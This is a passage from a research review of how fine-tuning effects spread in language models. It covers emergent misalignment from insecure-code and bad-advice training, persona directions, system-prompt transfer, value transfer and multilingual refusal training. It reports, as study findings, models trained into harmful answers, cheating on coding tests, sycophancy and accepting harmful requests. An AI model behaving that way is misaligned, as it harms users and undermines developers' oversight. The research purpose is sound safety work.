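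The method reduces each prompt's activations to 150 numbers by measuring how far they extend along 150 random directions. A regression then predicts the later scores from those numbers. On prompts left out of the fit, it explained between 22 and 52 percent of the variance. Its typical error was 16 to 21 points, compared with 24 to 27 points when predicting the average for every prompt.

These figures correspond to correlations of roughly 0.47 to 0.72 for single prompts, much stronger than the −0.23 estimated for distance. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Zhang and colleagues averaged many answers per prompt and fitted their regression to scores from the fine-tuned model. But the regression doesn't use the activations of the training data, so much of the variation between prompts can be predicted without measuring each prompt's distance from that data.

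Some of this predictability was probably there before any chat training. On the two larger sets of test prompts, the harmlessness of the fine-tuned models' answers correlated on average at 0.30 with that of answers from the pretrained model, which had no safety or instruction-following training. The training data also matters, since some questions kept relatively high alignment scores across several fine-tuned models, but the pattern was not identical across datasets.

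Zhang and colleagues also tested the link between similar activations and similar learning. They found the 128 directions along which the training prompts' activations vary most, and measured how much of each test prompt's activation lies along them. They then measured how well they could reconstruct the change fine-tuning made to the test prompt's activations from the changes it made to the training prompts' activations.

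The more a test prompt overlapped with the training prompts, the more similar the changes were. Halfway through the network, at the last prompt token, a curve fitted to this relationship explained 84 percent of the variation. When random directions replaced those from the training data, it explained 3 percent. These results match the learning argument's prediction, at least for the middle of the network. At the final layer, the curve explained only 26 percent, and averaging over all the prompt tokens lowered the mid-layer figure to 25 percent.

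Similar changes in activations don't necessarily produce equally harmful answers, though. The experiment covers three combinations of model, training data and test prompts, all with Qwen models.

### Task matters more than topic

A prompt can resemble the training data in several ways, including its topic and its task. If a model is trained on medical advice, a request to summarize a medical article shares the topic, while a request for financial advice shares the task. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated topic from task in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), fine-tuned models on harmful answers from one combination at a time, and tested them on all 12 combinations.

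Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. A model trained on harmful medical tutoring, for example, tended to stay misaligned when tutoring in other subjects. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because in both the model tells the user directly what to do. The researchers found the same pattern in an artificial language where they could set the similarity of tasks and topics independently.

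Askin and colleagues' result suggests when distance between activations would mislead, though they did not measure it. If a layer's activations mostly reflect the topic, a medical summary will be close to medical advice and financial advice will be far from it, which is the wrong order for predicting transfer. A layer that mostly reflects the task should do better. This may be one reason the best layer differs between models.

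Even within one combination of topic and task, some prompts drew misaligned answers more often than others. The researchers had a language model rate how easily each prompt allows a harmful answer that still makes sense, based on the prompt alone. Prompts with higher ratings drew misaligned answers more often after training. This property resembles the open-endedness in the distance experiment, and distance from the training data doesn't necessarily capture it.

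Li and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written answers. Askin and colleagues also used distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each token. They kept the prompts fixed and varied both the teacher and the model that wrote the answers. The table shows how often the student gave misaligned answers.

| Teacher misaligned on | Answers from a model misaligned on | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Financial tutoring |
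|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% |

Changing the teacher changed the pattern far more than changing the answers did. All four runs used the same prompts, so the distance from the training prompts to any test prompt was also the same. That distance therefore could not have predicted that the student's misalignment on medical tutoring would be about 65 percent with one teacher and 5 percent with another. A developer who uses distillation would at least need to know where the teacher misbehaves.

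The table also has an exception to the rule about tasks. When the teacher was misaligned on medical tutoring, the student was more misaligned on medical advice, which shares the topic, than on financial tutoring, which shares the task.

### Do some prompts move under any training?

The sharpest objection to forecasts of this kind comes from Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The forecast there uses gradients instead of distances between activations, so it is closer to the kernel calculation from which the learning argument derives. For each test prompt, Nadaf took one misaligned answer and one aligned answer of similar length. The prompt's margin is the log-probability the model gives the misaligned answer minus the log-probability it gives the aligned one. The forecast estimates how the first step of training would change the margin:

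first-step forecast = (gradient of the prompt's margin) · (direction of the first training step)

Nadaf computed this for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before fine-tuning, on 75 clusters of related prompts. The training data was either the insecure code or the version in which the user asks for insecure code for educational purposes. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on each dataset and measured how far the margins had moved at six points during training.

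The forecasts, calculated before training, predicted quite well which prompts would move most. They had Pearson correlations of 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual movements, and Spearman correlations of 0.62 to 0.67. They were as accurate after 20 steps as after 375.

But the forecast from one dataset predicted the movements caused by the other nearly as well. Across clusters, the two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.99 and differed by only about 7 percent of their shared level. Even a first step on harmless chat data pushed the margins toward the misaligned answers, more directly than a first step on insecure code did. Nadaf concludes that the forecast mostly captures how easily any fine-tuning moves each prompt's margin, and captures very little that is specific to harmful data.

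The margins also poorly predicted what the models wrote. Between 1.8 and 5.2 percent of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the educational version. In GPT-4o, Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers after training on insecure code.

The same objection could apply to the distance experiment. The correlation of −0.07 before harmful training suggests that answers to prompts near the training data weren't already more harmful, but those prompts might be ones that would start to draw harmful answers after harmful training of any kind. Distance would then correlate with harmfulness without being the reason for it.

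Nadaf's two datasets can't show whether distance from the training data matters, because they contain almost the same code. A prompt close to one is also close to the other, so we would expect the two forecasts to agree even if distance does matter. A test needs datasets that are far apart, such as medical advice and insecure code.

Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model on bad medical advice and another on insecure code, and tests both on the same prompts. If closeness matters, distance from the medical data should predict the harmfulness of the medical copy better than distance from the code does, and the reverse should hold for the other copy. A stricter version takes differences for each prompt:

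(harmfulness after medical training − harmfulness after code training) should fall as (distance from medical data − distance from code data) rises

If a prompt tends to move equally under both kinds of training, that tendency cancels out of the left side. Suppose an open question about diets scores 60 after medical training and 55 after code training, and a request to fix a script scores 20 and 15. The diet question is closer to the medical data and scores higher in the medical copy, as a distance forecast would predict. But both prompts score 5 points higher after medical training, so the kind of training data did not change which prompt was affected more.

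Li and colleagues, Nadaf, Zhang and colleagues, and Askin and colleagues do not report this comparison. It would take little work to run because Li and colleagues have already trained both Olmo and Gemma on insecure code and on bad medical advice, tested them on the same 822 prompts, and released the models.

Their results hint that the training data affects which prompts are easiest to change through fine-tuning. Distance from the medical data is strongly related to how open-ended a prompt is, and distance from the insecure code is not, so the two distances must rank the prompts differently. Yet each predicts harmfulness in the models trained on its own dataset. If the same prompts were always the easiest to change, that one order would have to match both rankings, which is possible but less likely.

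The closest thing to the missing control concerns a different effect. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained models on answers that are appropriate in one setting and tested them where the same behavior is not. One dataset recommends choosing animals by sex for breeding, and its test questions are about equality between people. Another encourages researchers to share data, and its test questions are about users' private data. The last describes dangerous acts, such as animals jumping off cliffs, and its test questions are about human safety. These are the percentages of misaligned answers from Qwen3-8B:

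| Test questions | Before training | Trained on breeding | Trained on data sharing | Trained on dangerous acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 1.6 | 29.2 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 3.6 | 15.3 | 3.1 |
| Physical safety | 6.3 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 17.0 |

Each set of test questions has a high rate only after training on the matching dataset. If any training changed the answers to some questions, all three trained models would do badly on those questions. Before training, the activations for the matching questions were also nearly as similar to the activations for the training questions as those were to each other.

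The researchers then changed the similarity directly by subtracting a multiple of the test questions' average activation from the activations of the training questions during fine-tuning. Misalignment fell substantially in most settings. The models also learned the training answers somewhat less well (the loss fell from 3.99 to 1.32, instead of to 0.94), so weaker learning may account for some of the drop in misalignment.

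This is the best evidence that similar activations help cause transfer rather than just accompany it. It applies only partly to emergent misalignment, because Bakman and colleagues built each pair of datasets to have similar structure and wording, and each dataset teaches a specific behavior. A habit of choosing by sex can hardly affect the answer to a question about private data, however close the activations are. But bad medical advice could teach a general willingness to harm, which might show up anywhere.

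### Closeness to the data or a shared persona?

The main rival to the closeness account is based on that possibility. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of writers. On the rival account, harmful training data is evidence about which kind to imitate, so fine-tuning makes the model act like a reckless or malicious writer everywhere. This would explain why the educational version of the insecure code did so little harm in GPT-4o, since a teacher might well write such code. Betley and colleagues also cite work with sparse autoencoders that found a "toxic persona" feature. Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on inputs unrelated to code.

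Nadaf provides some of the strongest evidence for this view. To find the directions that represent a persona, Nadaf ran the model on the same answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the answer's writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as careful. The answer's tokens were identical both times, so they can't explain the difference in activations. Nadaf did this separately for medicine, finance, sports and code, and took the four main directions from each. The average subspace overlap between topics was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

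Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5 percent. Adding the main persona direction to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned.

The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful behavior in the training data, so it may have blocked harmful learning altogether, not only its spread. When Nadaf removed the directions after fine-tuning instead, misalignment fell by only about a third. These results all come from one model.

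Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice to see whether the same components caused misalignment in each case. They ranked the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, by how much each pushed the activations in a misaligned direction. Three heads were among the top five for all three datasets. Restoring the top five heads' original outputs cut misaligned answers from 39 to 23 percent after medical training, 51 to 13 percent after financial training and 42 to 11 percent after sports training. The test used only nine prompts, but the drops were larger than for any random set of heads they tried.

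All three of those datasets consist of advice, and Li and colleagues argue that this is why such models look alike. For each fine-tuned model, they computed a misalignment direction, the average difference between its activations on misaligned and aligned answers. In Olmo, the direction from medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the direction from financial advice and −0.04 with the direction from insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3 percent.

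This is hard to reconcile with a single misalignment direction that every harmful dataset strengthens. It is easier to reconcile with Nadaf's persona directions, which span several dimensions and include some taken from code. Two fine-tuned models could move along different directions within the same small set.

Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with ways of making a model act maliciously without any training. If fine-tuning simply switched on an evil persona, they reason, telling the original model to be evil should produce a similar pattern across prompts. They used the four models trained on insecure code and all 2,000 prompts:

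| Correlation of distance with harmfulness | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 | −0.75 |
| System prompt to be evil | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | +0.69 | −0.08 |
| Eight examples of evil answers | +0.23 | −0.01 | +0.77 | +0.72 | +0.43 |

The averages support the argument, but the results for individual models are less clear. In Olmo, the evil system prompt produced the same relationship with distance as fine-tuning did. In Gemma, it produced a strong relationship in the opposite direction. The system prompt also made answers more harmful than fine-tuning did, with average scores of 50 and 28. A persona that fine-tuning has only partly switched on might still appear more readily on some prompts than others.

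Some evidence also fits poorly with the closeness account. Askin and colleagues took misaligned models and trained them on good answers from one combination of topic and task. Almost any combination restored good behavior nearly everywhere, regardless of which combination had caused the misalignment. If training mainly affected nearby prompts, good summaries should have done little to repair bad advice. To explain a similar result with distillation, the researchers suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training may make good behavior easier to restore than to remove.

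Distance from the training prompts also can't predict whether misalignment will appear at all. The secure and insecure code datasets contain different answers to much the same requests, so their centroids are nearly the same when researchers measure activations at the end of the prompt. Yet only the insecure answers cause emergent misalignment. Distance can at most forecast where harmful behavior will appear when the training answers are harmful.

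The two accounts could therefore be combined. The answers in the training data may determine which persona the model moves toward, while a prompt's similarity to the training prompts may determine how strongly that persona appears in the response. This would fit the effect of the educational version in GPT-4o, the effect of data format and the gradual decline with distance. It would also mean that prompts unlike the training prompts can still draw harmful answers, but less often.

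## Does it forecast spread across system prompts, values and languages?

In the emergent misalignment experiments, the test prompts differed from the training data mainly in what the user asked. In deployment, the system prompt or language can also differ while the questions stay the same. Training one value can also affect another. For example, teaching a model to give blunt feedback can change how it treats disagreement. Researchers have tried to forecast all three kinds of transfer from activations, but they measured different distances, and there is the least evidence for transfer across languages.

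### System prompts and the model's default

In 2026, OpenAI described a chatbot that learned to use creature metaphors under a nerdy persona prompt and then mentioned goblins in conversations where they did not belong. Zhao and colleagues cite this case and wanted to know why a habit learned under one system prompt only sometimes spreads to others.

They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four behaviors: mentioning goblins, keeping mathematical reasoning short, praising the user's arithmetic (a form of sycophancy), and cheating on coding tests. For each behavior they used 15 system prompts, with a separate model for each, which makes 2 × 4 × 15 = 120 fine-tuned models. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", characters such as an amnesiac and a counselor, and a string of random text. They tested each model under its training prompt and under other prompts,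 leaving out any that asked for the behavior, and calculated:

narrowness = behavior rate under the training prompt − average behavior rate under the other prompts

If a model mentions goblins in 60 percent of its answers under the training prompt and in 10 percent elsewhere, the narrowness is 50 percentage points.

For the forecast, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations under each system prompt, at the last input token, over their 10,000 web texts. They call this average, μ, the prompt's persona vector, and measured how far it lies from the vector for the default setting, which has no added system prompt:

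persona distance = average over middle layers of [1 − cos(μ(training prompt), μ(default))]

Behaviors stayed more confined when the training prompt was farther from the default. Averaged over the four behaviors, the Pearson correlation between distance and confinement was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, and the Spearman correlations were 0.60 and 0.47. A developer who used the distance to predict which of two training prompts would spread a behavior more widely would be right about 71 percent of the time for Qwen and 66 percent for Llama.

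These figures are less certain than you might expect from 120 models. With 15 prompts, a single Pearson correlation of 0.72 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.33 to 0.90. Averaging over four behaviors narrows the interval, but less than new prompts would, because the behaviors share most of their prompts.

Zhao and colleagues explain the result with a default persona, the helpful assistant a model plays unless instructed otherwise. They propose that this persona influences the model under every system prompt. Training under a prompt close to the default changes the shared persona, so the behavior spreads, whereas training under a distant prompt mostly changes something specific to that prompt. In one test, they trained Qwen without a system prompt to accept harmful requests. When they added a system prompt instructing it to refuse them, it still accepted 26.2 percent, while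 the original model accepted none under the same prompt.

They also restored the original model's activations at different tokens to locate the learned behavior. Restoring them at the system prompt's tokens removed more of the behavior in models that had learned narrowly, while restoring them at the tokens that open the answer, which are the same under every prompt, worked better in models that had learned broadly.

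### What distance to the default can't forecast

This distance doesn't depend on the deployment prompt, so it gives only one forecast for each training run, of how widely the behavior will spread on average. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests under a hospital-pharmacist prompt. The distance might indicate that refusal will spread less widely than it would after training with no system prompt, but not whether the model is more likely to refuse under a nurse prompt or a tax-adviser prompt. That would require the distance from the pharmacist prompt to each of the other two, and Zhao and colleagues don't report whether such distances predict anything.

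The same distance can also correspond to very different amounts of narrowness. Under the prompt describing a playful mentor, the distance was the same for all three behaviors, but narrowness was 61.9 points for goblins, 26.0 for sycophancy and 18.5 for cheating. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe the distance as a predictor of relative narrowness among training contexts, not a calibrated estimate of how far a behavior will spread.

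Part of the difference between behaviors may come from the definition of narrowness, which doesn't subtract how often the original model showed the behavior. If the original model already agreed with many wrong sums, sycophancy would seem to have spread to other prompts. This matters less when comparing prompts for the same behavior, because the starting rates are nearly the same.

### Moving a prompt closer to the default

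To test whether distance affects spread or is only correlated with it, Zhao and colleagues changed the distance before training the behavior. They matched the model's answers under the playful-mentor prompt to its default answers, using 8,000 web texts unrelated to the four behaviors. They also matched the playful-mentor answers to the model's answers as other characters. As a control, they matched two other prompts to each other and did not match the playful mentor to anything.

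| Preparation | Distance to default | Narrowness, goblins | Narrowness, sycophancy | Narrowness, cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Matched to default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Matched to amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Matched to angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Matched to competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Control (two other prompts) | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

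Matching the prompt to the default gave the widest spread for all three behaviors. It also widened the spread in repeat experiments with other training prompts. For cheating under a prompt describing a competitive person, narrowness fell from 34.6 to 2.0 points.

In the control run, the distance hardly changed, but narrowness fell by 9 points for sycophancy and rose by 7.5 for cheating. Since narrowness can change this much for reasons other than distance, the drop of about 11 points for goblins is weak evidence on its own. The drops of about 20 points for sycophancy and cheating are more convincing.

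Ordinary training can have a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins in the default setting, then trained sycophancy under other prompts. The goblin training moved those prompts closer to the default, and the narrowness of the later sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. Developers commonly train models in several stages, so they would need to measure the distance again before each stage.

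Spread also depends on the training method. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's answers in the default setting while it learned a behavior under another prompt. Without the penalty, Qwen models trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 56.0 percent of answers under that prompt and 39.4 percent under others. With the penalty, the rates were 61.0 and 4.5 percent. The distance measured before training was the same with and without the penalty, so it is only useful for comparing prompts within one training method.

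### How training on one value affects others

Liu and colleagues made forecasts for specific pairs of values. They took 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding unnecessary padding. They found enough preference data for 49 of them and trained a separate model on each.

They did this with four base models and two training methods, which gives eight sets of results. One method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model to favor one response over another. The other was supervised fine-tuning on synthetic examples. They tested the models on 11,188 scenarios that force a choice between two values. If a is a model's average score for following a value before training and a′ is its score afterwards, the transfer is

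G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the gap to 1, so G is 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5. Each set of results is a matrix with a row for each of the 49 trained values and a column for each of the 66 tested values.

The side effects were large. For Qwen-3-8B trained with DPO, the average effect was 0.33 on the value being trained and 0.18 on other values, ignoring whether those values rose or fell.

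Liu and colleagues compared five ways of representing a value as a list of numbers, and used the cosine similarity between two values to forecast transfer between them:

- A text embedding of the value's written description had a Spearman correlation of only 0.05 with the measured transfer.
- A text embedding of example answers, taking the difference between answers that follow the value and answers that oppose it, reached 0.30 to 0.37 across the eight sets.
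- The difference in weights between a model fine-tuned on the answers that follow the value and one fine-tuned on those that oppose it was less reliable, with a correlation as low as 0.08 in one set.
- Persona vectors, which here are the difference in average activations between the two kinds of answers, were among the best methods.
- The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the activations, which estimates the direction in which training would push them, was the other leading method.

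The best activation-based methods reached a correlation of 0.45 overall. Embedding the text of the behavior examples gave about 0.35, so much of the improvement over descriptions came from using examples at all. Activations added a smaller but statistically significant amount.

The result doesn't depend much on the layer, whereas in the emergent misalignment experiments the best layer varied from model to model. Similarities computed from persona vectors at other layers correlated above 0.9 on average with those from the chosen layer, except at the final layer of the Qwen models.

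### One-way transfer

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, but transfer may not be. Suppose training on honest feedback improves a model's resistance to crowd opinion by 0.4, while training on resistance to crowd opinion improves honest feedback by only 0.1. A similarity score gives the same forecast for both. To estimate how much this limits the forecast, Liu and colleagues correlated each matrix with a symmetrized version of itself. The correlations averaged 0.89, which they treat as the ceiling for any symmetric forecast.

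This ceiling makes transfer look more symmetric than it is. If the symmetrized matrix is the average of the two directions, each of its entries already contains half of the number it should predict. With a correlation of r between the two directions, the ceiling is

ceiling = √((1 + r) / 2)

The ceiling would be about 0.71 even if the two directions of transfer were unrelated, and a ceiling of 0.89 corresponds to an r of only about 0.58 between them. Measurement noise accounts for some of the mismatch, but training on one value can probably affect another much more than the reverse. Still, 0.45 is far below 0.89, so the similarity scores also miss something other than one-way transfer.

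The measured transfer matrices predicted each other much better than persona vectors predicted them. The correlations were 0.87 to 0.94 between models trained with the same method and 0.58 to 0.69 between the two training methods. A developer who had already measured transfer in one model could therefore use those results to forecast it in another more accurately than with persona vectors. The comparison somewhat favors the measured matrices, because every model faced the same scenarios and any quirks in the scoring would recur. Measuring a matrix also takes at least 49 fine-tuning runs.

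### Do similar values make a model more robust?

Developers train models on many values at once, so Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 sets of six values. They defined a set's coherence as the average cosine similarity between its persona vectors. To test robustness, they added a reply to the conversation that violated the trained values, presented it as the model's own, and had the user ask for more. A robust model would go back to following the trained values.

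Models trained on more coherent sets were more robust, with a Spearman correlation of 0.43 when coherence was computed from persona vectors. When it was computed from written descriptions, the correlation was 0.12, which is within the range of chance. With two other measures of robustness, the correlation for persona vectors rose to 0.58 and 0.62.

These correlations would probably be weaker for ordinary sets of values. Liu and colleagues chose sets to span a wide range of coherence, and a wider range usually strengthens a correlation. They also drew the values at random, whereas a company would choose values it expects to work together. They describe their best representations as only reasonably predictive and suggest testing them in more realistic training.

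### Languages: comparing models or comparing pairs

If activations can forecast transfer between values, they might also forecast it between languages. *Similarity All The Way Up* (Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin, 2026) compared how 12 older models represent 38 Indo-European languages. For each model, it measured how much the distribution of activations differed between every pair of languages, then built a family tree by joining the most similar languages first. The trees largely matched one that linguists had derived from shared vocabulary.

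Models with a closer match also did better on XNLI, a test in several languages of whether one sentence follows from another. Across eight models, the Spearman correlation between match and accuracy was 0.81 and 0.79 for two measures of overall match. For a stricter measure that requires identical small groups, it was 0.38 and not significant.

This is evidence about which models handle many languages well, but a developer usually has one model and needs to know which languages it will handle poorly. The correlation could also come from training data, since models trained on more multilingual text may both represent languages better and score higher. The multilingual versions of two of the models did match the linguists' tree better than the mostly English versions.

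In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave six small models four worked examples in one language and a question in another, covering 18 languages and seven tasks. They used centered kernel alignment to measure how similar a model's activations were on translated sentences in the two languages. This similarity predicted performance considerably better than grammatical or family resemblance did, although the strength of the relationship varied by task and model.

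The examples were only in the prompt, so no training took place. Performance depended heavily on the language of the question, and the model did best on English questions by a wide margin. The similarity between two languages may therefore partly reflect how well the model knows the language of the question.

Philippy and colleagues also report that languages in which models answer well make poor sources of examples, with a correlation of −0.93. This may be mostly an artifact of the scoring rather than evidence of strong one-way transfer, because a language's score as a source leaves out questions in that language. Even if the source language made no difference, English would look like a poor source because its average omits the easiest questions, and the correlation would be −1.

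### Training in English to reduce toxicity

The closest test of a forecast for safety training is in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024). Li, Yong and Bach used DPO on English examples to train several models to avoid toxic text. In mGPT, a small multilingual model, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 46.8 to 3.9 percent, averaged over 17 languages.

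One way to predict which languages will improve most is to measure how often a sentence can be matched to its English translation using the model's activations. On 200 translated prompts, this retrieval accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.73 with the percentage reduction in toxicity. Spanish, German and other Western European languages had high accuracy and large reductions, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest reductions.

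Retrieval accuracy can stay high even when the centroids of two languages are far apart. A model can encode that a text is in Swahili as a roughly constant shift in its activations. The shift increases the distance between the Swahili and English centroids, but each Swahili sentence can still be closer to its own English translation than to any other English sentence. If the trained behavior depends on meaning, retrieval accuracy should predict transfer better than centroid distance does.

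The amount of pretraining data in each language is a simpler explanation. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech also had the least pretraining data in mGPT. *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) found that the amount of pretraining data best explained how well training in English reduced bias and toxicity in other languages. A developer who knows that amount might not need to compare activations, but for most models only the company that trained them knows it.

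### Refusal training in twelve languages

Refusal may not transfer as toxicity does. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose ability to refuse others had removed. They trained copies of it to refuse in one of 12 European languages at a time, and tested each copy in all 12. These are some of the percentages of harmful requests that still got a harmful answer:

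| Trained in | English | French | Czech | Slovak | Lithuanian | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal training | 74.7 | 49.7 | 58.8 | 62.1 | 41.9 | 53.9 |
| English | 0.9 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| French | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| Czech | 10.5 | 6.5 | 1.2 | 6.1 | 16.1 | 18.8 |
| Lithuanian | 26.6 | 8.8 | 15.1 | 12.3 | 5.0 | 13.8 |
| Latvian | 35.0 | 12.3 | 23.9 | 18.4 | 18.0 | 8.1 |

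Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that refusal transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech, but the table has large exceptions. Training in French worked better in Slovak than training in Czech did, although Czech and Slovak are very similar. Lithuanian and Latvian are also closely related, but refusal transferred poorly between them in both directions.

Transfer also depended strongly on direction. English training removed 89 percent of the harmful answers in Latvian, while Latvian training removed 53 percent in English. A symmetric distance between the two languages can't predict both results. Training in the target language itself, where the distance is zero, worked best in only four of the 12 languages (English, German, French and Czech). In six of the other eight, English training worked best.

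Distance to the model's strongest language might predict spread across languages better, just as distance to the default setting predicted spread across system prompts. Training in English left an average of 2.7 percent harmful answers in the other 11 languages, compared with 16 percent after training in Lithuanian and 22 percent after training in Latvian. Krasnodębska and colleagues did not measure activations, so this hypothesis is untested.

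Their other results also make English-only training look less effective. After it, the 8-billion-parameter model often stopped answering in the user's language, with drops of nearly 40 percent for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Some of its safety in those languages may therefore come from switching languages. The 70-billion-parameter version kept to the user's language after the same training, but 13.5 percent of its answers in Slovak and 19.8 percent in Slovenian were still harmful.

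### Looking only at the part of the activations that matters for refusal

Most of the difference between a model's activations in two languages is unrelated to refusal, so some researchers compare only the part that is related to it. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) subtracts a model's average activation on safe English prompts from its average on harmful ones. It then measures whether harmful prompts in another language shift the activations in the same direction. The paper doesn't analyze the models' answers, so it doesn't test whether this similarity forecasts refusal.

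*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) identifies the neurons that matter most for safety in each language and measures how many two languages share. Languages with plenty of training text shared more of these neurons with one another than languages with little training text shared with them or with each other. This fits other researchers' finding that models refuse less reliably in languages with little training text, but the amount of text could explain both the lower overlap and the weaker refusals.

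Some evidence suggests that a direction shared between languages can affect refusal. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) takes a safety direction from prompts in English or Arabic, builds it into a model's weights, and measures refusals in both languages. Refusals of harmful requests consistently increased, but the strength of transfer varied between models, so a developer would have to check it in each new model.

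### Counting languages instead of pairs

Someone could test this directly with the RefusEU data that Krasnodębska and colleagues released, by measuring the activations for each of the 12 languages and checking whether any distance between them predicts the rates in the table. The 12 languages form 132 ordered pairs, but these are not independent because each language appears in 22 of them.

*The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) shows how treating pairs as independent can mislead. The experiment added a grammar-related direction from one language to a model's activations while the model processed text in another, and tested whether the benefit declined with linguistic distance. Treating all 272 language pairs as independent gave a p-value of 0.0006. Shuffling the labels of the 17 languages, which keeps each language's pairs together, gave 0.155, which is not significant. The same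 caution applies to the values matrix, whose 3,185 pairs of different values come from only 66 values.

Rahbar also found that weak transfer can originate in the training language. Small classifiers trained to detect grammatical errors transferred worse between more distant languages, with a correlation of −0.66. But for four of the five most distant languages, the classifiers failed even in the language they were trained on. Without those four languages, the correlation was −0.47, though removing them also narrowed the range of distances.

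The refusal results could have a similar problem. After training in Latvian, 8.1 percent of the model's answers in Latvian were still harmful, the highest rate for any model tested in its own training language. It may have transferred poorly partly because it learned less from the Latvian examples, regardless of Latvian's distance from the other languages.

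## Can transfer be scored from the training data before any training?

The distance between training prompts and deployment prompts doesn't reflect the answers the model learns to give, so it can't distinguish training on secure code from training on insecure code. Some researchers have therefore tried to predict the effects of training from the original model and the whole dataset, including the answers. This work is part of a field called transferability estimation. If the predictions are accurate, a developer can fix the data before paying for a training run.

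### Choosing a model to fine-tune

The field began with a different problem, how to choose which pretrained model to fine-tune on a small labeled dataset, such as a set of X-ray images. Fine-tuning dozens of candidate models takes a lot of compute, so the classical scores rank them after a single pass of the dataset through each one.

Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, use the labels that a model already knows. Suppose a model can tell dogs from cats, and the new task is to tell wolves from lions. The model gives each of two wolf pictures a 90 percent probability of being a dog, and each of two lion pictures a 90 percent probability of being a cat. The score takes three steps:

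1. Run the model on the new pictures and record its probabilities for the old labels.
2. Estimate how likely each new label is, given each old one. Here, "dog" means wolf 90 percent of the time.
3. Combine the two into a prediction of the new label, and average the logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer.

LEEP = average of log Σ P(right new label | old label) × P(old label | picture)

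For a wolf picture, the combined probability of "wolf" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The figure is the same for a lion picture, so the LEEP score is ln 0.82 = −0.20. Scores closer to zero are better, and a model that couldn't tell the pictures apart would score ln 0.5 = −0.69.

Language models usually have no such fixed labels. In *LogME*, You, Liu and colleagues (2021) use the activations instead, and calculate how well a linear readout of them could account for the new labels. The single best readout would overfit a small dataset, so they average over all possible readouts w:

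evidence = ∫ p(w) × p(labels | activations, w) dw

Here p(w) is a bell curve centered on zero. The method chooses the curve's width and the noise level that maximize the evidence, then divides the logarithm of the evidence by the number of examples. The method was up to 3,000 times faster than fine-tuning.

Both scores compare many models on one task, and both need labeled examples of that task. A developer who wants to know where a behavior will spread has nearly the reverse problem, with one model, one training set and many contexts. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a transferability score shouldn't be symmetric, because going from a hard task to an easy one differs from going the other way. That point applies here too, since refusal training also transferred asymmetrically between languages.

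### The best score depends on the test

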